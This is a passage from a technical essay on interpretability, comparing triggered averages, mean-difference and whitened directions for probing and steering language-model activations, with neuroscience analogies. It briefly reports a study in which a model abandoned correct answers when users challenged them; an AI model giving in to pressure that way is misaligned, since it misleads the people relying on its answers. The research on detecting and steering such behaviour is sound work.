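Researchers still use the method when they want a comparison that needs no access to the network's internals. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it with 4,000 masks per image. But large black areas are unfamiliar to most networks. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how networks misclassify partly hidden inputs even when the relevant parts remain visible. The importance scores then partly measure the effect of the masking itself.

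### The words before a word

For a language model, the trigger can be a chosen output word, such as "guilty". A researcher runs the model on a large collection of texts and records every place where it predicts "guilty" as the next word. For each distance before those places, the researcher calculates how frequently each word occurs and subtracts its overall frequency in the texts. The result is a triggered average with one value for every word at every distance.

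Suppose, far more simply than in any real model, that the model predicts "guilty" whenever the last word is "pleaded" and ignores everything else. Let one text in 100 be about a court case. In these texts, "judge" makes up 1 per cent of the words, and elsewhere 0.01 per cent. With made-up but plausible figures for the other words, the average might be:

| Word | Distance | Share before "guilty" | Share overall | Average |
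|---|---|---|---|---|
| pleaded | 1 word | 100% | 0.002% | 1.00 |
| defendant | 2 words | 40% | 0.01% | 0.40 |
| the | 3 words | 35% | 5% | 0.30 |
| judge | 50 words | 1% | 0.02% | 0.01 |

Only the first row reflects something the model uses. "Defendant" and "the" appear because "pleaded" needs a grammatical subject, which often begins with "the". Changing either word would not affect the prediction.

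"Judge" appears because the topic is a common driver of "judge" and "pleaded". Its value looks small, but the word is 50 times as frequent before "guilty" as elsewhere. It would be just as frequent 500 words back, as long as the text was still about the trial. The topic therefore adds a constant offset, as slow drift does in a neural recording, and a similar remedy helps. Taking the baseline only from texts about court cases reduces the average for "judge" to zero but hardly changes the average for "the", because the grammar is the same in every text.

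Whitening isn't practical here because the window has 2.5 million values (50,000 possible words at each of 50 distances), and its covariance matrix has more than six trillion entries. A real model also combines words in ways that no single filter can describe. For example, "not" just before "guilty" may have a different effect from "not" ten words earlier.

### Replacing and removing words

Replacing every word with one drawn at random would remove both grammar and topic. In the example, only "pleaded" would remain in the average. But if words were drawn at their usual frequencies, "pleaded" would come last in only one sequence in 50,000, so 100 predictions of "guilty" would take five million sequences. A real model would probably not predict "guilty" after a string of unrelated words, and the average would then describe how the model handles gibberish.

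Replacing only some words keeps the text mostly readable. One then compares the probability of "guilty" when a given word is kept with its probability when that word is replaced. This would correctly assign no effect to "judge" and "the".

However, the result depends on how many words one replaces. Suppose a name appears twice in a text, and the model can repeat it as long as either copy remains. If each copy has a 10 per cent chance of replacement, keeping one copy raises the probability of the name by 0.1, because the other copy is usually still there. If the chance is 50 per cent, keeping that copy raises the probability by 0.5. The model and the text are the same in both cases, so these scores mean little without the replacement rate.

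A random word also isn't a neutral substitute, because it can break the sentence or suggest a new topic. *OmniTrace* (2026) measured how much the substitute matters when hiding a whole passage. Replacing the passage with copies of one average token lowered the probability of each token in the answer to about 18 per cent of its previous value, whichever passage was hidden. With blank tokens, the probability stayed at about 97 per cent, so the test with average tokens measured the damage done by the filling.

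Researchers disagree about using a mask token instead. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) recommends it as a way to remove a word's meaning without creating an unfamiliar input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that this works only for models trained to fill in masked words, and that ordinary language models, which are trained to predict the next word, never learn a token that stands for missing input. The second argument seems stronger, since a token can be neutral to a model only if training made it so.

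Leaving out whole sentences requires no substitute for them and usually still leaves normal text. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used this to find which sentences in a supplied document led a model to make a particular statement. They kept or dropped each sentence with equal probability, recorded the probability of the original statement, and fitted a linear regression that favours few nonzero weights. In one example, 32 random versions were enough for a document of 98 sentences, because only two sentences had much effect.

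This method is closely related to a triggered average. Each sentence is removed independently of the others, so the covariance matrix of the removals is diagonal and whitening would only rescale the result. Without the preference for few nonzero weights, a sentence's weight is the mean score when it is included minus the mean score when it is removed.

The scores identify sentences that influenced the statement, including ones the model misread. A sentence that supports the statement can score zero if the model relied on something it learned in training. In a sports report, for instance, the two Rackers field goals of 21 and 25 yards may support an answer that doesn't require both.

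Repeating the removals for every answer takes a lot of computation. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) instead trained a predictor to estimate the removals' effects from the model's attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on earlier ones. Training took the equivalent of 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new answer then took less than half the time of a single run. The predictor performed about as well as methods that repeat the removals for each answer. However, it was trained on cases where the researchers blocked the model's access to random tokens, half of them on average, so any distortion these gaps cause will carry over into its predictions.

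## Triggered averages over internal activations

A window of 50 words has far too many possible values to whiten, but a language model represents the same text more compactly. At each token, every layer computes a list of a few thousand activations, which depend on all the text so far. Averaging these lists instead of the words gives a list of the same length. Researchers call this average a direction because one can picture it as an arrow in a space with one axis per activation.

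The usual way to find such a direction is to collect activations from texts that have some property, such as praise, and from texts that lack it, then subtract the mean of the second set from the mean of the first. Researchers use this *mean difference* as a *probe*, to detect whether the property is present, and for *steering*, where they add it to a model's activations to change what the model writes.

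### The mean difference as a triggered average

Let $p$ be the share of cases in which the label or output is present, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_1$ the mean activation in those cases, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_0$ the mean in all the others. The overall mean is $p\boldsymbol{\mu}_1 + (1-p)\boldsymbol{\mu}_0$, so the triggered average is

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_1 - \big[p\boldsymbol{\mu}_1 + (1-p)\boldsymbol{\mu}_0\big] = (1-p)(\boldsymbol{\mu}_1-\boldsymbol{\mu}_0)$$

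The mean difference and the triggered average therefore point in the same direction and differ only in length. The triggered average is 99 per cent as long as the mean difference if the trigger occurs in 1 per cent of cases, and half as long if the trigger occurs in half of them.

The whitened average has a counterpart too. The Fisher discriminant is the direction that best separates two groups relative to the spread within each group. Write $\Delta$ for the mean difference and $C_W$ for the covariance matrix within the groups, averaged over both. The Fisher discriminant is

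$$\mathbf{w}_F = C_W^{-1}\Delta$$

Whitening uses the covariance matrix of all cases together, $C$, which also includes the variation between the two groups:

$$C = C_W + p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

Multiplying the Fisher discriminant by $C$ gives

$$C\mathbf{w}_F = \Delta + p(1-p)\,\Delta\,(\Delta\cdot\mathbf{w}_F) = \big[1+p(1-p)\,\Delta\cdot\mathbf{w}_F\big]\,\Delta$$

The factor in square brackets is a positive number, so multiplying both sides by $C^{-1}$ shows that the whitened average, $C^{-1}\Delta$, points along $\mathbf{w}_F$. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses this relation to show that the best probe and the mean difference are distinct.

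Researchers often have fewer examples than activations, and $C_W$ then has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker add the ridge constant $\lambda$. With so few examples, shrinking $\lambda$ to zero gives the part of the mean difference that lies in directions where examples of the same group happen not to differ, rather than the Fisher discriminant. With more examples, they probably would differ in those directions. The size of $\lambda$ also has to suit the model. The average variance of an activation within a group was about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B, so a value much larger than the covariances in Llama could have almost no effect in Gemma.

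### Labels and outputs as triggers

Sadeghi and Becker derived their truthfulness direction by comparing activations for true and false answers to a standard set of questions. For sentiment, they compared activations for positive and negative restaurant and shop reviews. In both cases the trigger is a label from the dataset. The average therefore shows how the model's activations differ between two kinds of text, but not whether that difference affects what the model writes.

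Suppose a model answers "true" whenever a statement sounds familiar. Half of all statements are true, and 80 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones sound familiar. One activation is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and another is 1 for familiar statements and 0 for the rest.

| Trigger | Truth activation | Familiarity activation |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | 1 | 0.6 |
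| The model answers "true" | 0.6 | 1 |
| The statement is true, whitened | 1 | 0 |
| The model answers "true", whitened | 0 | 1 |

(The whitened rows are rescaled so that the larger entry is 1.) With the outside label as the trigger, the truth activation ranks first, although the model doesn't use it. Whitening makes this worse because it removes familiarity, the only activation that affects the answer. With the model's own answer as the trigger, whitening leaves only familiarity. So only an average triggered on the model's answer gives information about the output, and a better correction for correlations can't fix an average triggered on the outside label.

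In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use a model's own behaviour as the trigger. They collected 4,706 conversations in which the model answered a question correctly and the user then challenged the answer. The model switched to a wrong answer in 2,217 conversations and kept the right one in 2,489. They computed a direction as the difference between the mean activations in the two groups, averaged over every token of the second reply.

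That window includes the output itself, like a spike-triggered average that extends past the spike, so the average mixes what led the model to give in with the effects of what it had already written, such as an apology. As Fel and colleagues trained the model further, they recomputed the direction by running the same conversations through the changed model with the old labels. Those labels describe what an earlier version did, so they are outside labels for the changed model.

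Averaging activations over a window that ends before the output is closer to the method used on neurons. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studies backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. The paper derives its directions from activations several tokens before the model backtracks, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. It takes this timing as a sign that the directions are causally relevant. But as with neurons, a common cause could explain the timing. For example, a hard problem could change the earlier activations and also lead to backtracking later.

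Many triggers depend partly on the model's output and partly on something else. Sadeghi and Becker also built a direction for "unknown", using activations from the end of each question, before the model had answered. The trigger was that none of the model's six answers was correct, which depends on both the model and the answer key. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), the researchers instructed a model to show or suppress each of 240 character traits, had its responses scored for the trait, and took the difference in mean activations. The model wrote the responses itself, but with the instruction still in its input, so some of the difference may reflect being told to be dramatic, for example, rather than the drama in the response.

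### Opposite conclusions from the same equation

Physiologists treat the raw average as a distorted filter and whiten it to correct the distortion. In an influential brain-imaging paper, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) recommend the opposite conversion. They argue that a classifier's weights are misleading and should be converted back into a pattern before being interpreted.

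Their simplest example has two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Someone who took large weights as a sign of brain activity would wrongly conclude that the brain signal is equally strong in both channels.

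In another example, the uninformative channel gets even more weight than the informative one. A person moves either the left or the right hand. The first channel averages 1.5 for one hand and −1.5 for the other, while the second averages zero for both. Within each condition, the covariance matrix is

$$C_W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the mean difference, (3, 0), by $C_W^{-1}$ gives (7.1, 14.3). The second channel gets twice the weight of the first, although it contains no information about the hand, because it helps cancel the noise in the first. When the noise pushes the first channel up, it tends to push the second down, so adding twice the second channel removes much of the noise. The variance within each condition falls from 1.02 to 0.42, while the gap between the conditions stays at 3. With a threshold at zero, the first channel alone misclassifies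 about 7 per cent of movements, compared with about 1 per cent for the weighted sum.

To find where the signal appears, Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of all the data:

$$\mathbf{a} \propto C\mathbf{w}$$

If both hands move equally often, $C$ is the same as $C_W$ except that 3.27 replaces 1.02. Multiplying $C$ by (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0), which correctly shows the signal in the first channel only. But $C\mathbf{w}$ is also the formula for a spike-triggered average with correlated Gaussian inputs, where physiologists try to undo the multiplication by $C$ that Haufe and colleagues recommend.

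They tested the conversion on simulated data with 64 channels in a square grid. The signal appeared in two corners. A much stronger distractor appeared in one of those corners and in a third. They trained classifiers on 100 such datasets and compared the results with the signal's true pattern.

| | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Classifier weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Classifier weights, penalty favouring few nonzero weights | 0.65 |
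| Classifier weights, ridge penalty | 0.76 |
| Weights converted into patterns | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label | about the same as the converted weights |

All the classifiers put large weights on the corner that contained only the distractor. These weights were consistent across datasets, so they would have passed a significance test. Penalties brought the weights somewhat closer to the pattern, but a classifier with few nonzero weights can still be using a signal present in many channels.

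The last row of the table shows a case where the conversion adds little. For two groups, the covariance of each channel with the label is proportional to the difference between the group means. Haufe and colleagues show that converting the weights of a least-squares classifier gives exactly this covariance. The classifier whitens the mean difference and the conversion undoes the whitening, so one could compute the mean difference directly and skip the classifier. The conversion is more useful when the signal has no label, as when an algorithm separates a recording into unknown sources.

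### What the filter and the pattern describe

A neuron's inputs cause its spikes, and its filter is a physical property of its synapses and membrane. In the hand example, the movement is correlated with changes in the brain, which the channels pick up, and a researcher builds a classifier to guess the movement from the channels. The weights (1, 2) belong to the classifier, and nothing in the brain has to compute the weighted sum of the channels. The pattern describes the brain, or at least the recording.

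The two views are compatible because the filter describes what a unit computes, while the pattern shows where a signal appears. Whitening is therefore appropriate for a physiologist who wants to know how a cell weights its inputs, but not for someone who wants to know which channels carry a signal. Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about experiments that control brain activity with light and measure the resulting behaviour. Brain activity is then the cause and behaviour the effect, so the interpretable model is the one that predicts behaviour from brain activity.

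The interpretation of a triggered average over a language model's activations depends on the trigger. If the trigger is an outside label, the activations respond to the text much as channels respond to a moving hand. The mean difference shows how they respond, and the whitened average is a good detector of the label, though the model may never use it. If the trigger is the model's own later output, the activations are inputs to that output, and the whitened average estimates how the rest of the network uses them. This estimate is probably rough, because the layers in between are rarely equivalent to a single weighted sum and the activations may not be Gaussian.

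Fel and colleagues show how the two fit together in the linear case. If a concept changes by an amount $\delta$, the activations move by $\delta\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the concept's pattern. A later unit with the filter $\mathbf{w}$ then changes its weighted sum by

$$\delta\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v})$$

To predict the effect, we need both the pattern of the concept and the filter of the unit that reads it. In the hand example, a unit that read only the second channel would not respond to the movement. Haufe and colleagues introduce their paper with the question of where a surgeon can cut without damaging a function. A pattern can't fully answer that question for the same reason, since a region may show a signal clearly because it receives a copy that nothing else depends on.

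### How far apart the two directions are

In real language models, the filter and the pattern are usually very different. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had two models reason step by step through 25 kinds of task. They then copied activations from single points in the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether it answered correctly. The correctness of that answer is an unusually informative trigger because it depends on what the model does when someone changes its activations.

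They trained 150 probes to predict the result from the copied activations. They compared directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The typical cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. Between the pattern and the mean difference it was 0.99, as expected from the algebra for least-squares classifiers.

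*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which concerns conflicting instructions, reports even smaller values. The average absolute cosine was 0.02 between the mean difference and its whitened form, and 0.07 between the mean difference and the weights of a logistic probe. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.01. All three directions still separated the two outcomes cleanly, so good separation is almost no evidence that a direction resembles the pattern.

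Fel and colleagues offer an explanation in terms of variance. For two groups of equal size and a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1, let $G$ be the gap between the group means along $\mathbf{v}$, $V$ the variance of the activations along it, and $R^2$ the squared correlation with the label. Then

$$G^2 = 4\,R^2\,V$$

The Fisher discriminant maximises $R^2$, and the mean difference maximises $G$. A direction along which the activations hardly vary can separate the groups almost perfectly if the groups differ along it by a tiny but consistent amount. The Fisher discriminant favours such directions, while the mean difference favours those along which the activations vary a lot.

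Tiny differences are also harder to estimate. When Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe on five overlapping parts of the data, the cosine between the two least similar sets of weights was typically about 0.83, compared with 0.99 for the mean differences. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) reports a similar comparison between separate halves of the data. For English texts in one model, the cosine was 0.86 for mean differences and 0.52 for probe weights. For Yoruba texts in the same model, the values were 0.11 and −0.02, so neither method gave a usable direction. A reproducible direction can still be the wrong one, since a second concept that always accompanies the first will be in the average every time.

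### PatternNet

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, extended the argument of Haufe and colleagues to deep networks. They start with a unit that has two inputs:

$$\mathbf{x} = y\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first term is the signal, which contains the value $y$ that the unit should output. The second is a distractor, a random amount $\varepsilon$ that affects both inputs equally. The filter (1, −1) cancels the distractor and returns $y$. If the distractor pointed in another direction, the filter would have to change direction too, even if the signal stayed the same. The weights therefore depend largely on the distractor.

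Let $y$ be 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ be 3, so that the inputs are 3.5 and 3. A common attribution method multiplies each input by its weight. This gives contributions of 3.5 and −3, which add up to the output of 0.5 but consist mostly of distractor. Kindermans and colleagues multiply the weights by the signal alone, which gives 0.5 and 0. This correctly shows where the 0.5 came from. Although the second input's contribution is 0, it still affects the unit, because raising it by 1 lowers the output by 1.

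In a real network, nobody knows in advance which part of the input is signal. Kindermans and colleagues estimate its direction from the covariance between the inputs and the unit's own output:

$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[\mathbf{x},y]}{\sigma_y^2}$$

This is a triggered average for an output that varies by degree. It weights each input by how far the output is above or below its mean. In the example, it gives (1, 0).

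Many units in image networks set negative sums to zero. Such a unit only has to cancel the distractors that are present when its sum is positive, and these may differ from the ones present when it is silent. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate separate directions for the two cases. For positive sums, the direction is

$$\mathbf{a}_+ = \frac{E_+[\mathbf{x}y]-E_+[\mathbf{x}]\,E[y]}{\mathbf{w}\cdot\big(E_+[\mathbf{x}y]-E_+[\mathbf{x}]\,E[y]\big)}$$

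where $E_+$ is the mean over inputs with a positive sum. The numerator averages those inputs, weighting each by how far the output is from its overall mean. The denominator scales the result so that the filter's response to it is 1.

PatternNet explains a whole network's answer by working backwards from the output, layer by layer. It follows the procedure for computing a gradient but uses each unit's estimated direction in place of its weights. This produces a picture of the signal in the input image. A variant called PatternAttribution multiplies the directions by the weights and produces a map of how much each pixel contributed.

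In the first of two tests on VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs, Kindermans and colleagues subtracted the estimated signal from each unit's input and measured how well a weighted sum of the remainder could predict the unit's output. If the estimate is good, the remainder should predict the output poorly. In the higher layers, using the weights as the signal direction was hardly better than using random directions, while both estimated directions did much better. The version with separate directions for positive and negative sums had its main advantage in the last few layers.

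This test favours the estimated directions because Kindermans and colleagues derived them to do well on it. It shows that the weights are a poor guide to where the signal lies in photographs, but it is not evidence against the weights as a description of what each unit computes, since the unit multiplies its inputs by them.

The second test covered the whole network. They divided each photograph into patches of nine by nine pixels and replaced each patch with its average colour, starting with those a map marked as most important. The faster the network lost confidence in its original answer, the better the map. The version with two directions per unit did best by a large margin. The version with one direction did worse than the plain weights and better only than replacing patches in random order. So an estimator that solves the linear example perfectly can still give poor maps for a deep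 network, and PatternAttribution's success seems to depend on treating active and silent units separately.

### Two concepts that occur together

Noise and co-occurring concepts can both make a mean difference diverge from a filter. Whitening does not always correct for the co-occurrence.

Let A be the property that a text is in French and B that it is about France. Each adds a fixed direction to the activations, $\mathbf{a}$ for A and $\mathbf{b}$ for B, both of length 1. B is present in 90 per cent of texts with A and in 10 per cent of texts without it. The mean difference for A is then

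$$\Delta = \mathbf{a} + (0.9-0.1)\,\mathbf{b} = \mathbf{a} + 0.8\,\mathbf{b}$$

Nearly half of this direction concerns the topic and not the language.

Now add independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every activation. Among texts with A, the presence of B still varies, with a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the same is true of texts without A. The covariance matrix within the groups is therefore

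$$C_W = 0.09\,\mathbf{b}\mathbf{b}^{\top} + \sigma^2 I$$

If $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are at right angles, the whitened average is proportional to

$$\mathbf{a} + \frac{0.8\,\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+0.09}\,\mathbf{b}$$

Whitening reduces the weight on directions that vary a lot within the groups. It removes most of $\mathbf{b}$ when the noise is small, because $\mathbf{b}$ is then one of those directions, but leaves most of it when the noise is large and the variation due to B is minor by comparison. Keeping $\mathbf{b}$ then helps a probe, because the topic is a useful clue to the language when the direct evidence is noisy.

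In general, the two directions may overlap. If their cosine is 0.6, the whitened average becomes proportional to

$$\mathbf{a} + \left(0.8 - \frac{0.09 \times 1.4}{\sigma^2+0.09}\right)\mathbf{b}$$

where 1.4 is the product $\mathbf{b}\cdot\Delta$. The table gives the results for both cases, with the angle between each direction and $\mathbf{a}$.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Directions at right angles | Directions with a cosine of 0.6 |
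|---|---|---|
| 0.1, whitened | $\mathbf{a}+0.08\,\mathbf{b}$ (5°) | $\mathbf{a}-0.46\,\mathbf{b}$ (27°) |
| 0.3, whitened | $\mathbf{a}+0.40\,\mathbf{b}$ (22°) | $\mathbf{a}+0.10\,\mathbf{b}$ (4°) |
| 1, whitened | $\mathbf{a}+0.73\,\mathbf{b}$ (36°) | $\mathbf{a}+0.68\,\mathbf{b}$ (21°) |
| Any, mean difference | $\mathbf{a}+0.80\,\mathbf{b}$ (39°) | $\mathbf{a}+0.80\,\mathbf{b}$ (23°) |

When the directions overlap and there is little noise, the whitened average is further from $\mathbf{a}$ than the mean difference is. As the noise shrinks to zero, the whitened average approaches $\mathbf{a} - 0.6\,\mathbf{b}$, which is orthogonal to $\mathbf{b}$. This is an excellent filter because it responds to A and ignores B completely, but it is the wrong pattern, since the activations of a text that turned French would move along $\mathbf{a}$. The close match at a noise level of 0.3 is a coincidence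 that occurs because two errors nearly cancel.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, describe the same geometry for the truth of a sentence. One direction is perpendicular to the plane that separates true sentences from false ones. The other is the direction an activation would have to move to change from representing a true sentence to representing a false one, or the reverse. The two directions coincide if every other feature is uncorrelated with truth and perpendicular to it.

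In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of this in image networks by inserting artificial concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin. They ran the same image through the network with and without the concept to see how it changed the activations. In all 13 layers tested and for all three datasets, the pattern matched this change better than the classifier's weights did, though the weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

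Converting the filter into a pattern returns the mean difference, which still contains $0.8\mathbf{b}$, so this doesn't isolate $\mathbf{a}$ either. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that when two brain processes are correlated, the pattern for one also highlights channels that belong to the other.

What has to be removed is the correlation between the concepts, not the correlation between the activations. If half of all texts are in French and the researcher has labels for both concepts, there is a simple solution. The mean difference for B is $\mathbf{b} + 0.8\,\mathbf{a}$, so

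$$\frac{\Delta_A - 0.8\,\Delta_B}{1-0.8^2} = \frac{\mathbf{a}+0.8\,\mathbf{b}-0.8\,\mathbf{b}-0.64\,\mathbf{a}}{0.36} = \mathbf{a}$$

This is the whitening formula for two correlated inputs, with the labels in place of the inputs. It gives the right answer regardless of the noise or how much the directions overlap.

Choosing texts in which B is equally common with and without A achieves the same result without the calculation, because B then cancels out of the mean difference. Fel and colleagues assume this balance when they show that the mean difference equals the concept's own direction.

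Researchers often balance other concepts by using pairs of texts meant to differ in a single respect, but the pairs can differ in other ways too. In the pair "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green", the false sentence is also the one with "not" in it, so an average over many such pairs would mix falsehood with negation. Adding pairs like "Grass is purple" and "Grass is not purple", where the true sentence contains "not", cancels the negation. Labelling and balancing work only for concepts that the researcher has thought of. If French texts also tend to be longer, and nobody has labelled or balanced their length, the direction for length will remain in the average.

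## Testing an average by changing inputs or activations

With any average, unlabelled concepts or hidden drivers may mean that the input accompanied the output without affecting it. An intervention can show whether the input had an effect, because it changes the input independently of whatever normally changes it.

Suppose a hidden source is on in half of the time bins, and a unit fires whenever the source is on. A recorded input matches the source in 90 per cent of bins but has no effect on the unit.

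| How the input gets its value | Chance of a spike, input on | Chance of a spike, input off | Triggered average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Set by a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both rows use the same calculation. In the second row, the average correctly shows no effect because the coin, like white noise, has no connection to the hidden source.

### Making a single neuron fire

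Physiologists often look for a connection between two neurons by counting the second neuron's spikes at each delay after a spike in the first. This is a triggered average of what follows the spike instead of what precedes it. A narrow peak at 2 to 3 milliseconds suggests a synapse, but in simulations by Burak and colleagues, unconnected neurons that shared an input also produced sharp peaks.

*Pyramidal Cell-Interneuron Circuit Architecture and Dynamics in Hippocampal Networks* (2017) tested such inferences in behaving mice. The researchers inferred connections from excitatory pyramidal cells to inhibitory interneurons, then controlled the pyramidal cells' spikes with light or with an electrode beside the cell. Platkiewicz, Saccomano and colleagues reanalysed the recordings in *Monosynaptic inference via finely-timed spikes* (2019). In one pair, the interneuron still tended to fire within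 a few milliseconds of the pyramidal spikes that the electrode evoked. This is strong evidence for a synapse, but not quite conclusive, because the stimulation only partly separates a cell from the activity around it. In another pair, the peak in the interneuron's firing sat on top of a broader hump, so the two cells probably also shared a slower input.

Counting every spike in such a peak would exaggerate the effect of the synapse. Measuring by how much would require repeating the same brain activity without the synapse, which is possible only in a simulation. Platkiewicz and colleagues simulated two integrate-and-fire neurons with private noise and a shared input that jumped to a new random level every few milliseconds. They ran each simulation twice with identical noise, once with the synapse and once without. They defined the causal effect as the number of spike pairs at the peak delay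 that disappeared when the synapse was removed.

Their method for estimating this number from spikes alone assumes that the shared input changes more slowly than the synapse acts. Moving each of the second neuron's spikes to a random time within, say, its 10-millisecond interval preserves the slow changes and destroys the precise timing. The pairs that remain are due to chance. Subtracting them gives too low an estimate, because the procedure also moves the spikes that the synapse caused, and some of those land at the right delay again. The corrected estimate is

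$$\hat\theta = \frac{S - cT}{1-c}$$

Here $S$ is the number of pairs at the right delay, $T$ is the number of spikes in the second neuron that share an interval with a spike in the first, and $c$ is the chance that a randomly placed spike lands at the right delay. If $T$ is 1,000, $c$ is 0.1 and $S$ is 280, simple subtraction gives 180 and the corrected formula gives 200. The corrected formula is right because, if the synapse caused 200 spikes, a tenth of the other 800 would land at the right delay by chance, for a total of 280.

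When the researchers added a known number of synaptic spikes to simulated recordings, the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true number in 93.3 per cent of 1,000 trials. The estimates were worse for synapses whose current faded slowly, because their effects overlapped in time with those of the shared input. The method assigns each spike either to the synapse or to the background, which makes little sense for a weak synapse that can fire the cell only together with other inputs. If the shared input fluctuates faster than the chosen interval, its effect is counted as the synapse's, so stimulation remains the better test.

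### Probing and steering in three language models

In a language model, one can add a direction to the activations and measure what changes. Sadeghi and Becker did this in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B to find out whether the direction that best detects a concept also steers it best. For each model and concept, they compared 14 directions: the raw mean difference $\Delta$, and the mean difference whitened with 13 values of the ridge constant $\lambda$. They set $\lambda$ to multiples of $\lambda_0$, the average variance of an activation within the groups, ranging from $0.001\lambda_0$, where whitening is almost complete, to $1000\lambda_0$, where it has nearly vanished.

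They tested each direction in two ways:

- **Probing.** They scored new texts by their activations along the direction, and calculated how often a text with the concept scored higher than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5.
- **Steering.** They added the direction $\mathbf{w}$ to the activations $\mathbf{h}$, giving $\mathbf{h} + a\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\mathbf{w}$, where $a$ is the strength. For truthfulness, they measured how much this increased the model's preference for the true answer over the most likely false one. For sentiment, they ended the start of a review with "Overall, the experience was" and compared the probabilities of eight positive and eight negative words.

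A direction could seem to steer well just because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at the same side effect, measured on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia:

$$K = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{x} \text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the steering changes the model's next-token probabilities. The limit was small, between 0.001 and 0.003 nats.

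For both concepts in all three models, probing worked best near $\lambda_0$, with scores of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the raw mean difference. Steering worked best at 10 to 316 times $\lambda_0$, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. The table shows how strongly the direction at $\lambda_0$ steered each model, as a fraction of the mean difference's effect.

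| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Truthfulness, matched texts | 0.29 | 0.19 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment, matched texts | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.54 |

The matched rows come from a control experiment in which Sadeghi and Becker computed the sentiment directions from the steering prompts themselves. In the main experiment, they had computed the directions from up to 120 words of a review but steered on prompts that contained only the first 24. With matched texts, the near-best probe lost most of its steering effect. An intermediate direction had steered sentiment 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the mean difference in the main experiment, but this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31 per cent in Qwen. An average from one kind of text can therefore poorly predict the effects of interventions on another.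 The value of 1.30 for Gemma mostly reflects a weaker mean difference, whose effect fell by two thirds when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt.

They then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For each, they found the range of directions that performed within one standard error of the best, both for probing and for steering. The steering range lay closer to the mean difference than the probing range did in 59 of the 60 combinations, and the two ranges didn't overlap in 55 of those. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference had practically no steering effect. The combinations share three models and two datasets, so this is much less evidence than 59 independent experiments would be, but it rules out the choice of layer as the explanation.

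A simple approximation explains most of the pattern. Suppose the output responds only to the part of the push that lies along the mean difference. Then

$$\frac{\text{effect of }\mathbf{w}}{\text{effect of }\Delta} \approx \frac{a_{\mathbf{w}}}{a_\Delta}\cos(\mathbf{w},\Delta)$$

where $a_{\mathbf{w}}$ and $a_\Delta$ are the strengths at which the two directions reach the permitted side effect. The strongly whitened directions had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit allowed pushes just 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. With a cosine of 0.25 and a push 1.5 times as hard, the predicted effect is 0.38 of the mean difference's. Across the 14 directions, the predictions had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured effects. They were too low for Gemma and for sentiment, so other parts of the push must matter there too.

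The result fits the distinction between filters and patterns. When dataset labels are the trigger, the whitened direction is only good for detecting which kind of text is present, while the mean difference follows how the activations move between the two kinds. Later layers probably respond to such movements because they occurred in training.

### Steering towards "unknown"

The third concept was "unknown", whose trigger depends partly on the models' own answers. Each model answered 4,000 factual questions six times, with permission to say "I don't know", and the direction comes from comparing the questions it never answered correctly with the rest. The models had abstained on between 68 and 92 per cent of the questions they never answered correctly, so the direction mainly separates abstentions from correct answers, rather than ignorance from knowledge.

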